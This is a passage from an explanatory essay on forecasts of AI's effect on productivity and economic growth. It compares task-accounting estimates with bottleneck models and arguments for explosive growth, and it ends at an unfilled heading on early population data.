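If AI can shorten the delay, its gains will arrive sooner but may also end sooner. Most published forecasts count only the savings from doing existing work more cheaply, a method that Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". Those savings stop growing, and the late plateau begins, once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it. The best-known estimate of the plateau's height is Acemoglu's forecast of a gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

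### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu's method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that handling invoices makes up 2 percent of an economy's costs, and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. Firms can now produce everything they produced before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, and they can use the spare staff and equipment to produce more. TFP therefore rises by about 0.2 percent. In general:

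*TFP gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving*

Oliner and Sichel used the same kind of multiplication for computers. When the changes are small, a forecaster doesn't need to know where the spare staff will go, because firms in a competitive economy have already put workers and machines where they earn the most. Moving a few more from one use to another therefore hardly changes total output. The formula becomes unreliable for large changes.

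### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu calculates the share of output affected from two numbers. The first is exposure, the share of work that AI could make much faster. A study of language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues put exposure at 19.9 percent of US output, weighting each task by its economic value.

But firms won't automate a task unless doing so is profitable. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied this for computer vision, which lets machines do work such as inspecting products. They estimated that at current costs, US firms would profit from using it in only 23 percent of the tasks where it could help. Acemoglu applied that figure to all work exposed to AI and estimated that AI would be profitable in tasks making up 4.6 percent of the economy.

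The cost saving also has two parts. Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one in which ChatGPT made professional writing about 40 percent more productive and one in which an AI assistant helped customer service staff resolve 14 percent more problems. The average is 27 percent. It applies only to labour costs, which Acemoglu puts at 53.5 percent of the total cost of exposed work, so the total cost of an affected task falls by about 14 percent. Multiplying everything together gives:

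*0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent*

(An earlier draft put labour's share at 57 percent and arrived at 0.71 percent.)

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, while many other tasks depend on details of the situation that are hard to teach. Accounting for these harder tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53 percent, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of published estimates.

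Output per hour would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest in more equipment. Forecasters often allow for this by multiplying the TFP gain by about 1.5, which would turn Acemoglu's 0.66 percent into about 1 percent.

### The same formula with a result ten times as large

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table compares their inputs with Acemoglu's, using figures from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows what Acemoglu's result would have been if he had changed only that input.

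| Input | Acemoglu (percent) | Aghion and Bunel (percent) | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this change alone (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output exposed to AI | 19.9 | 60 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of exposed work worth automating | 23 | 50 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5 | 57 | 1.07 | 0.7 |

The tenfold difference comes from several inputs whose ratios multiply. Exposure matters most, and it is also Aghion and Bunel's weakest choice. Their 60 percent comes from a study that compared AI's abilities with those each job requires, while two studies of individual tasks put exposure at only 18.5 and 19.9 percent. A job may require abilities that AI has without AI saving much time in it. Aghion and Bunel nevertheless apply a 40 percent saving, taken from experiments on tasks that suited AI well, to all the exposed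 work that is worth automating.

They have a better case on the share of work worth automating. Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent is based on AI getting no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, close to the 24 percent a year that Baily and colleagues found for graphics processors. At that rate, Svanberg projects that about half of the exposed tasks would become profitable to automate within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent would.

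To estimate the saving in labour costs, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment that Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow. Programmers with an AI assistant finished that task 56 percent faster. Aghion and Bunel also used a later result from the customer service study, in which the gain had grown from 14 to about 25 percent after a few months.

Combining Acemoglu's exposure figure with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs gives a productivity gain of about 2.3 percent over ten years, more than three times Acemoglu's result but only a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Their estimates range from 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible inputs to 1.24 with the highest.

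The formula can also produce a large estimate. The MIT Stone Center calculates that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which relies on similar multiplication, implies TFP gains of 2.1 percentage points a year until 2030. The scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks and more than doubles productivity whenever people use it for those tasks.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from earlier technology waves. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital wave of 1996 to 2007. They suggest that AI could raise growth by about as much. The historical figures include the effects of other changes in those years, such as Europe's recovery from war, so they are better treated as upper limits on what electricity and computers contributed.

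In both episodes growth later fell below its earlier rate. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the boost from AI adoption to be temporary. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, also projects a plateau. According to Cunningham, it expects AI to raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The largest annual contribution, 0.2 percentage points, comes in 2032.

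### How the inputs have changed since 2023

Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI systems of 2023. The coding assistant in Aghion and Bunel's third experiment was also an early one, which suggested lines of code as the programmer typed. Programmers can now give an AI agent a whole job, such as finding and fixing a bug, and the agent edits the files and runs the tests itself.

The savings per task now look much larger. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help made them about 80 percent faster. Replacing Acemoglu's 27 percent with 80 percent, with his other assumptions unchanged, raises his estimate of the ten-year gain to 2 percent.

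Anthropic's own forecast was far higher because it assumed that AI would spread throughout the economy. Anthropic weighted the time saved in each occupation by that occupation's share of wages, and estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* puts the equivalent TFP gain at 1.1 points, assuming that workers receive about 64 percent of income.

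Anthropic later cut its estimate by about half after counting the tasks at which Claude failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses used Claude through their own software, it succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours. The lower forecast still relies on Claude's guesses about how long tasks take people, and users tend to give Claude work it does well.

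Coding offers better evidence because researchers can observe what programmers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of changes developers saved by 40 percent. Adding interactive and then autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent. A forecaster who put the 180 percent into Hulten's formula would overstate the gain, since slower steps limit how much software gets finished.

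Exposure is harder to update. Better models should be able to help with more work, but Baily and colleagues cite a 2026 warning that estimates of exposure depend heavily on assumptions. These assumptions matter because exposure accounts for more of the gap between the two forecasts than any other input.

With Aghion and Bunel's other inputs and an 80 percent saving, the formula gives a TFP gain of 13.7 percent over ten years, or about 1.3 percentage points a year. This is about the amount by which labour productivity growth rose in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s. Combining the 60 and 80 percent figures is very generous, since there are doubts about both. If these were the only gains from AI, growth would still fall back once firms had made the savings.

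### What the formula leaves out

Factory electrification shows how much a calculation based on existing tasks can miss. Powering the machinery accounted for only about 5 percent of production costs, so by Hulten's formula even free power would have raised productivity by about 5 percent. Yet manufacturers who installed electric motors often reported gains of 20 or 30 percent, because they could rearrange the whole factory. Similarly, an estimate of the time AI saves on writing emails will miss the gain if a company finds a way to work without most of them.

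New products are missing for a similar reason. In 1990 a forecaster could have estimated how much computer networks would save on postage, but not the value of services nobody had invented yet. The Penn Wharton forecasters warn that their projections ignore new products and quality improvements. The formula also doesn't count new tasks that AI may create for people, though Acemoglu points out that some new uses of AI could do more harm than good.

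The formula also treats the saving on each task as a single event, although AI may keep getting cheaper and better after it takes over the task. Jones and Tonetti argue that this later improvement is the main benefit of automation. A firm that replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same saves nothing at first, but it gains later because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti find that this difference in improvement rates has historically been at least 5 percentage points a year.

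If AI took over the 4.6 percent of the economy in Acemoglu's calculation and then improved at that relative rate, it would add about 0.23 percentage points to growth every year, more than three times Acemoglu's annual figure. That would continue for as long as those tasks kept their share of total costs, but the share may shrink as the tasks get cheaper.

Another problem is that Hulten's formula can understate the gain when savings are large. If a task that makes up 5 percent of costs becomes 90 percent cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 4.5 percent. That is about right if firms need only the same amount of the task as before. But if they keep spending 5 percent of their budgets on it, and so buy ten times as much, output could rise by about 12 percent. The gain depends on how well more of that task can make up for less of others, which is the subject of the debate about bottleneck tasks.

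Finally, AI may speed up research. Aghion and Bunel leave this out of their estimate but think it could raise the growth rate permanently. They cite AI systems that predict protein structures and suggest new materials, but note that scientists still have to test the materials in the laboratory.

Some omissions could make the forecasts too high. Aghion and Bunel worry about a lack of competition, which they suspect helped end the computer boom. In their account, large technology companies raised productivity, then became so dominant that they discouraged innovative newcomers. The same companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

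Even economists who doubt the boldest predictions about AI now expect more than these one-time savings. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. Output would double in 15 years at 4.7 percent growth, but rise by only about 35 percent at 2 percent. To account for the difference, AI would have to make the economy almost 50 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent gain in TFP would raise output by only about 10 percent, even with extra investment.

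### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

Whether growth falls back depends on what kind of invention AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three earlier inventions.

The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, and almost every job needs light, so it raised productivity noticeably. But once every workplace had light bulbs, installing more brought no further gains. In his calculation, Acemoglu treats AI's productivity gains as one-time in the same way.

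The dynamo, which supplied factories with electric power, led to further inventions and new ways of organising production. Each of these temporarily raised productivity growth, as the light bulb had, and together they kept growth higher for longer. A technology that keeps improving also prolongs growth, because falling costs make it worth using in more places.

The microscope made research more productive. Baily and colleagues argue that inventions like this can raise growth for a sustained period because they make later discoveries easier.

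The categories overlap. Baily and colleagues point out that demand for electric light led to central power stations, so even the light bulb prompted other inventions. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

The evidence for the dynamo comparison is fairly good. AI has spread well beyond its makers, although unevenly. In May 2026, 31 percent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 percent across all sectors. Companies have also built many products on top of AI models. ChatGPT was one of these, since people had previously needed a specialist website or their own programs to use OpenAI's models. Later examples include coding agents, robot navigation software, and agents that handle medical appointments and insurance claims.

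Baily and colleagues look for better results at the same cost, because getting a better model by spending ten times as much on it is not a productivity gain. Until 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A new generation of Nvidia chips introduced that year produced about four times as much text for roughly the same electricity.

But further inventions don't always bring gains. In one study, radiologists who used AI to help with diagnoses got disappointing results because they had trouble judging when to trust it. Hospitals often can't justify buying AI on financial grounds alone. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI appears to have the traits of a general-purpose technology, but they cite Baily and colleagues' evidence, so their conclusion isn't independent support.

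The case for generative AI as a microscope, a tool that helps researchers make discoveries, is weaker. It can sharpen images from imperfect telescopes, fill in missing data and simulate experiments. Baily and colleagues offer three signs that researchers are using it. US patents related to AI rose by about 50 percent after 2018 and stayed at the higher level. Scientists account for a much larger share of Claude use than of employment. And in each quarter since 2023, about 60 listed companies have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors.

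None of this shows that research has become cheaper. The number of patents began rising years before ChatGPT, and the patents cover inventions in AI rather than discoveries made with it. A company can talk about using AI in research without discovering anything. Baily and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether AI saves researchers time on writing once they have checked and edited the drafts.

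They also question whether generative AI can uncover fundamental laws or only learns useful rules of thumb. The Navier–Stokes result weakens that doubt in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. But most research that raises productivity still has to work in a factory, in a hospital or on a farm.

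## Bottlenecks: why fast progress in some tasks can leave total output slow

AI may help a chemist find a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to give it to patients and wait to see whether it works. If the trial takes three years, even a chemist who works a hundred times faster will bring the drug to market only a little sooner. The trial is a bottleneck task, one that limits total output because it is essential and hard to improve. Many economists who accept that AI is improving very quickly still expect moderate growth, because they think the economy is full of such tasks.

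### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied the economics of the string quartet. A quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers produce far more than they used to and earn much higher wages. Musicians' pay has to rise too, to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

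Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects much more than music. Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that people spend a growing share of their money on healthcare, education and restaurant meals because other things have become so cheap to produce.

These changes in spending can slow the whole economy. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose productivity grows by 4 percent a year, and half on services whose productivity doesn't grow. Overall productivity then grows by 2 percent a year. If the goods' share of spending falls to a fifth, overall growth falls to 0.8 percent, although productivity growth hasn't slowed in either sector.

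Whether the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which people use more of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price of one task halves compared with the price of the others:

- If the elasticity is 1, firms use twice as much of the task, and its share of spending stays the same.
- If it is 0.5, they use about 41 percent more, and spending on the task falls by about 29 percent relative to spending on the others.
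- If it is close to zero, they use hardly any more, and relative spending on the task falls by half.

Above 1, firms spend a growing share on the cheaper task, and enough of it can make up for a shortage of the others.

### How much output rises when some tasks become free

A simple imaginary economy shows how much the elasticity matters. Labour is the only input, every task is equally important, and any worker can do any task. AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited. If the elasticity *e* is below 1, output is multiplied by:

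*(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − e))*

Part of this gain comes from workers moving to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the output of each task by 1/(1 − s). With an elasticity near zero, the whole gain comes from this move. With a higher elasticity, firms can also do more of the free tasks so that they need less of the scarce ones. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis might catch more illnesses early and need fewer operations. If the elasticity is 0.5 and 30 percent of tasks become free, each of these effects multiplies output by 1.43, and together they roughly double it.

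The table shows how many times its original size output would be.

| Elasticity | 5 percent of tasks free | 30 percent free | 90 percent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.66 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.04 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 4.16 | 10,000 |

Gains can be large despite bottlenecks. Even with an elasticity of substitution near zero, output rises tenfold if 90 percent of tasks become free. But a forecaster who is unsure whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.75 can predict little about an economy in which AI does most of the work.

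These are one-time increases in the level of output, so their effect on annual growth depends on how quickly the tasks become free. Doubling output in three years takes growth of 26 percent a year, but doubling it in 15 takes less than 5 percent. The higher rate is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which reports that growth in its model may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

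The example generously assumes that anyone can do any job. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the people and machines AI replaces add nothing to the remaining tasks. In its scenario, AI does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, the paper's formula raises output by only about 19 percent (the paper reports 18). If the displaced workers could all do the remaining human jobs equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent. The gain would probably be somewhere in between, since some accountants could become electricians but many could not.

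### The precedents of farming and computing

Farming is the classic example of an industry that became far more productive without speeding up the whole economy. According to Jones and Tonetti, US farm TFP grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, a roughly tenfold increase, while TFP in private business as a whole grew by 1.2 percent a year. But as food became cheaper to produce, farming shrank as a share of the economy. Harford thinks that if farm productivity doubled again tomorrow, it would barely register in the GDP statistics. If farming made up 1 percent of output, for instance, halving its costs would free only about 0.5 percent of the economy's resources.

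However, farming is an imperfect test of the elasticity, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price doesn't change. They can only eat so much, but their demand for medical advice or entertainment may not be limited in the same way.

Computing is a better test because people have kept finding new uses for it. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

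Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms were using computers for more tasks, which should have raised the share, but falling computer prices more than offset this, as one would expect if the elasticity is below 1.

The share rose during the productivity boom of the late 1990s, so the precedent doesn't show that computers had no effect on growth. It is also weak evidence about the range of tasks AI will take over. Computers mostly automated routine work, while AI can also do work that nobody has reduced to fixed rules, such as writing a legal argument. If AI spreads to enough tasks, its share of the economy could grow even as each task becomes cheaper.

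### Steady growth with almost everything automated

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) found that bottlenecks could keep growth steady even as machines took over nearly all work. In its model, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. People move into the tasks that are left and produce more of each.

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives long-run growth of about 2 percent a year, even though machines would do 63 percent of tasks after 100 years and 98 percent after 400. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the owners of machines eventually receive only about a third of all income. Workers receive the rest, because the few tasks that still need people are essential and expensive.

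This could explain why growth stayed steady through two centuries of automation, but the result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Growth accelerates in another of their simulations, where other technology also improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth can also explode if machines take over every task. Aghion and colleagues accept that economists don't know enough about automation to say which path is realistic.

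### Seventy years of automation as a guide

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the path of automation instead of assuming it. Because official statistics don't record how much American work machines have taken over, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. On these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

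Jones and Tonetti then divided TFP growth into two parts:

*TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)*

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of progress. For private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share is 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That gives the actual TFP growth rate of about 1.2 percent, nearly all of it from machines. (Across all the sectors they studied, the gap is at least 3 points in the March 2026 version, rather than the 5 points given earlier. They label the numbers preliminary.)

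Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87 percent less by 2023, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Its actual share in 2023 was 42 percent.

The weak point is that Jones and Tonetti rely on ChatGPT to estimate the speed of automation, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data would no longer show that machines drove most of the growth.

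The projection adds research to the model and lets machines take over research tasks too. It uses an elasticity of 0.3, the average in a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, although some recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. The projection has two versions, each with a different rate of machine improvement.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
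|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people (points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Economic growth at the start (percent a year) | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth (percent a year) | 2.5 by 2075 | Over 6 by 2030, almost 10 by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 percent above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

(Infinite income is a mathematical result and not a prediction. It means that growth has accelerated beyond what the model can describe.)

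In the slower projection, whether machines will eventually do everything makes almost no difference to growth over the next 75 years, because the growth paths look the same until automation nears the last human tasks. In the faster one, it matters within a few decades. But the faster projection starts at about twice the economy's actual growth rate, so its dates are probably too early. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect something in between.

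Their long-run result is very sensitive to the rate of automation. Under their approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if every task is eventually automated and firms automate more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks a year. They estimate a rate of 1.7 percent for private business from ChatGPT's answers, which can't be accurate enough to show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. Near the threshold, though, growth accelerates so slowly that crossing it would change little this century.

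### Can inventors aim at the bottlenecks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nobody in Jones and Tonetti's model can direct research at a bottleneck. Their single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so hard tasks get automated only through general progress. In a real economy, whoever can remove the most expensive bottleneck stands to earn the most. Baumol's effect increases that reward over time, because people spend more and more on whatever is still hard to produce.

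History partly supports this argument. Cornish tin mines adopted fuel-saving steam engines early because their coal was expensive. But teaching and nursing have been expensive for decades, and nobody has found a way to raise their productivity nearly as fast as that of factory work. A large reward helps only if a solution is feasible, so Coey's argument depends on AI making more solutions feasible.

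Coey also points out that the model assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines. In practice, a nurse might use AI to decide which patients to see first. If AI makes people better at bottleneck tasks, output can rise long before machines take those tasks over. The omission is serious because much of today's AI use involves helping someone with part of a job.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that companies could build up as they build up machinery. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people at any automated task. Digital workers could still change the speed of automation, and Coey argues that decades of past data can't reflect the abilities AI has gained in the last few years.

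*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) also disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the speed of automation. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than they assume. It quotes 13 percent as their fastest projection for that year, while their March version has just under 10 percent. The projections evidently depend on details that are still changing.

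Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a model that includes them. Until someone builds one, economists can't say how much directed research would speed up growth, but Jones and Tonetti's slower projection probably understates the effect of AI that can work on the bottlenecks.

### The work of checking AI

AI can also create a new bottleneck, because people responsible for a result have to check what AI has produced. Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax".

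Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a court filing, or four hours to check one that AI wrote in a minute. AI makes the lawyer about two and a half times as productive, and a faster AI would add almost nothing. If checking took twelve hours, writing the filing without AI would be quicker.

Failing to catch AI's mistakes can be embarrassing. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a bankruptcy filing that contained citations invented by AI. The firm's review had missed them, but the opposing lawyers found them. Frey expects such mistakes to do more harm as AI agents start to move money and change computer systems without human approval.

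Frey compares two studies to show when checking AI's work matters. AI helped customer service staff, whose work is standardised and easy to judge. But in a trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code.

That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well today's coding agents work. The more recent study of GitHub developers, in which changes to code increased much faster than the number of projects, is better evidence for a bottleneck.

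Checking may itself come to require less human work. Computers can already verify a mathematical proof or run thousands of tests on a program. Checking will be harder to automate where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is right, as in much of medicine and law. Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts, and then run short of experienced people to check them.

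Frey proposes, among other remedies, keeping records of where each claim came from and setting clear standards for how carefully people must check AI's work. If these work, the verification tax will delay AI's gains but not permanently limit them, much as old factory layouts delayed the gains from electric motors.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will exceed 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that growth theory allows the economy to explode too. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

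1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, including the many industries that are slow to change.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated. They may instead spend more on scarce physical things, such as land, or on services they prefer to get from another person.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of what the economy gains.
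5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Baumol's effect is the main threat to the second condition. If AI makes legal documents almost free and people need only a few more of them, spending will move to other things, and further progress in legal AI will add little to GDP.

Weak links also make the fourth condition harder to meet. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that they can slow AI's benefits, which depend on every essential link working, while speeding up its harms, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. For example, an attacker may need to disable only one of a company's essential systems to halt its work.

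Moll and Imas overstate their case by requiring all five conditions. In the simple example with an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free doubles output without any improvement in research. If that took seven years, growth would average more than 10 percent a year. But the surge would be temporary, and it would require automation on that scale in every industry at once. Sustaining that growth rate would require much more, so the fifth condition becomes important once the easier tasks have been automated.

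Moll and Imas stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. That baseline is still more than twice the usual US rate. Bottlenecks can therefore be a reason to expect historically fast growth if AI automates enough of the work around them.

In August 2026 Moll bet $40,000 that US real GDP per person would not grow by 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho bet another $200,000 on the same side. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 against them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) requires the economy to be 15 percent above its previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

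At these four-to-one odds, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so people can take that side while thinking they will probably lose. The bet also tests only part of the essay's claim, since it ends in 2033 and sets a higher threshold than double-digit growth. If the economy grew by 12 percent in 2032, Moll would have been wrong about what AI could do but would still be on course to win the bet.

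## Replacing labour: the case for explosive growth

Many bottleneck tasks limit growth because they need people, and firms can't increase the supply of people. A haulage company can order twice as many lorries, but the number of drivers in a country depends on how many children families had decades earlier. AI that could do all the work people do would remove this limit, since the economy could use part of its output to build more AI. Growth of 30 percent a year would then follow from fairly ordinary growth theory.

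### Why machines alone can't keep growth going

A standard production function, using the 30 percent share of income for capital from growth accounting, is:

*output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7*

If an economy doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 percent, because there are too few people to use the extra machines well. Each further round of investment adds less output than the one before. Since new machines have to be paid for out of output, all investment eventually goes to replacing machines that wear out. In this model, growth can continue only if technology improves or the workforce grows.

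If AI can do the work, the economy can double its workers along with its machines, and output doubles too. It is like building and staffing a second copy of every factory. A shortage of labour then never limits investment.

New ideas make the effect stronger, because every factory can use the same idea at once. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) relies on an estimate for the US implying that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent, even though ideas are getting harder to find. An economy that doubled its machines, AI workers and research would therefore produce about 2.5 times as much.

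The table shows three imaginary economies that each double their inputs four times. In all three, inputs initially grow by 5 percent a year, the share of output invested stays the same, and nothing wears out.

| What the economy can build up | Output after one doubling | Output after four doublings | Growth of inputs by then (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.23 times | 2.3 times | 0.7 |
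| Machines and workers | 2 times | 16 times | 5 |
| Machines, workers and ideas | 2.5 times | 39 times | 12 |

Growth fades in the first economy, stays steady in the second and keeps accelerating in the third. Mathematically, the third economy becomes infinitely large within a finite time, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster projection.

Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth still accelerates if doubling machines and AI workers raises output by only a little over 60 percent, because better technology makes up the rest. Without AI workers, machines and ideas fall well short of that threshold, which may be why growth in rich countries has been steady.

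### The price of an artificial worker

Even without new ideas, growth could be explosive if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the US economy would grow by 30 percent a year if it saved 20 percent of its output and could build an AI worker for about $15,000.

They also estimate the actual cost at about $15,000. This assumes that AI needs as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 calculations a second. But the brain might do ten times as many. An AI worker would then cost $150,000 at the same chip prices, and growth in their model would be only about 6 percent.

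Two other choices make the result look stronger than it is. Their estimate divides the cost of a chip and its electricity by three years of computing, so $15,000 pays for roughly one year of an AI worker's labour, but the model treats that sum as the price of a worker who lasts. The model also assumes that machines and AI workers lose little of their value each year. If they lost 30 percent, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output would spend all its savings on replacements and wouldn't grow. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that saving 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30 percent.

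Falling chip prices could more than make up for both problems. Erdil and Besiroglu cite evidence that the cost of computing halves about every two and a half years, which would cut it to a sixteenth in a decade. Robots are a harder problem because the calculation leaves out their cost. An industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000, and nobody knows how far mass production would lower the price of one that could do most physical work.

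### The long acceleration of world growth

Supporters of this argument think something similar has happened before. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence, so when farmers produced more food, the population grew. A larger population had more new ideas, including better ways to farm, which fed still more people. The economy could in effect build up its supply of workers, so growth should have accelerated.

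The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 using estimates of world population over the past million years. As Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer mostly assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence, so he could use population as a proxy for output. Until about 1960, each time the population doubled, its growth rate rose to roughly 2.3 times its previous level.

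*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the same history as a series of jumps. The economy grows at a steady rate for a long time, then a new way of producing things takes over and growth settles at a much faster rate. The table shows the simpler of Hanson's two versions.

| Way of producing | Began to dominate | Time for world output to double | Growth (percent a year) |
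|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BCE | 230,000 years | 0.0003 |
| Farming | 4700 BCE | 860 years | 0.08 |
| Transition to industry | 1730 | 58 years | 1.2 |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4.7 |

(The last rate is higher than most estimates, partly because the underlying data include a large allowance for improvements in the quality of goods.)

Using only the data up to 1900, this version would have predicted a 35-fold rise in world output by 2000. The actual rise was 37-fold. The more complicated version that Hanson prefers would have predicted only a 22-fold rise.

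Hanson also estimated what another jump like the earlier ones would look like. In his preferred version, world output would double about every two weeks. But that forecast relies on just three jumps, one of which is from the growth of animals' brains to the growth of the human population.

Roodman fitted a smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks such as epidemics. In this model, the growth rate rises by about 46 percent each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about a third less time than the last. The doubling times add up to a finite number of years, and the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047.

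Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, but he thinks the result suggests that the world economy may be less stable than it has recently appeared. It could grow much faster, perhaps because of AI, or collapse if it used up something essential. The curve fits recent decades badly. For output to become infinite by 2047, it should already have been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year in 2019, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year.

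An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed instead, as the average number of births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

### How good are the figures for early populations?

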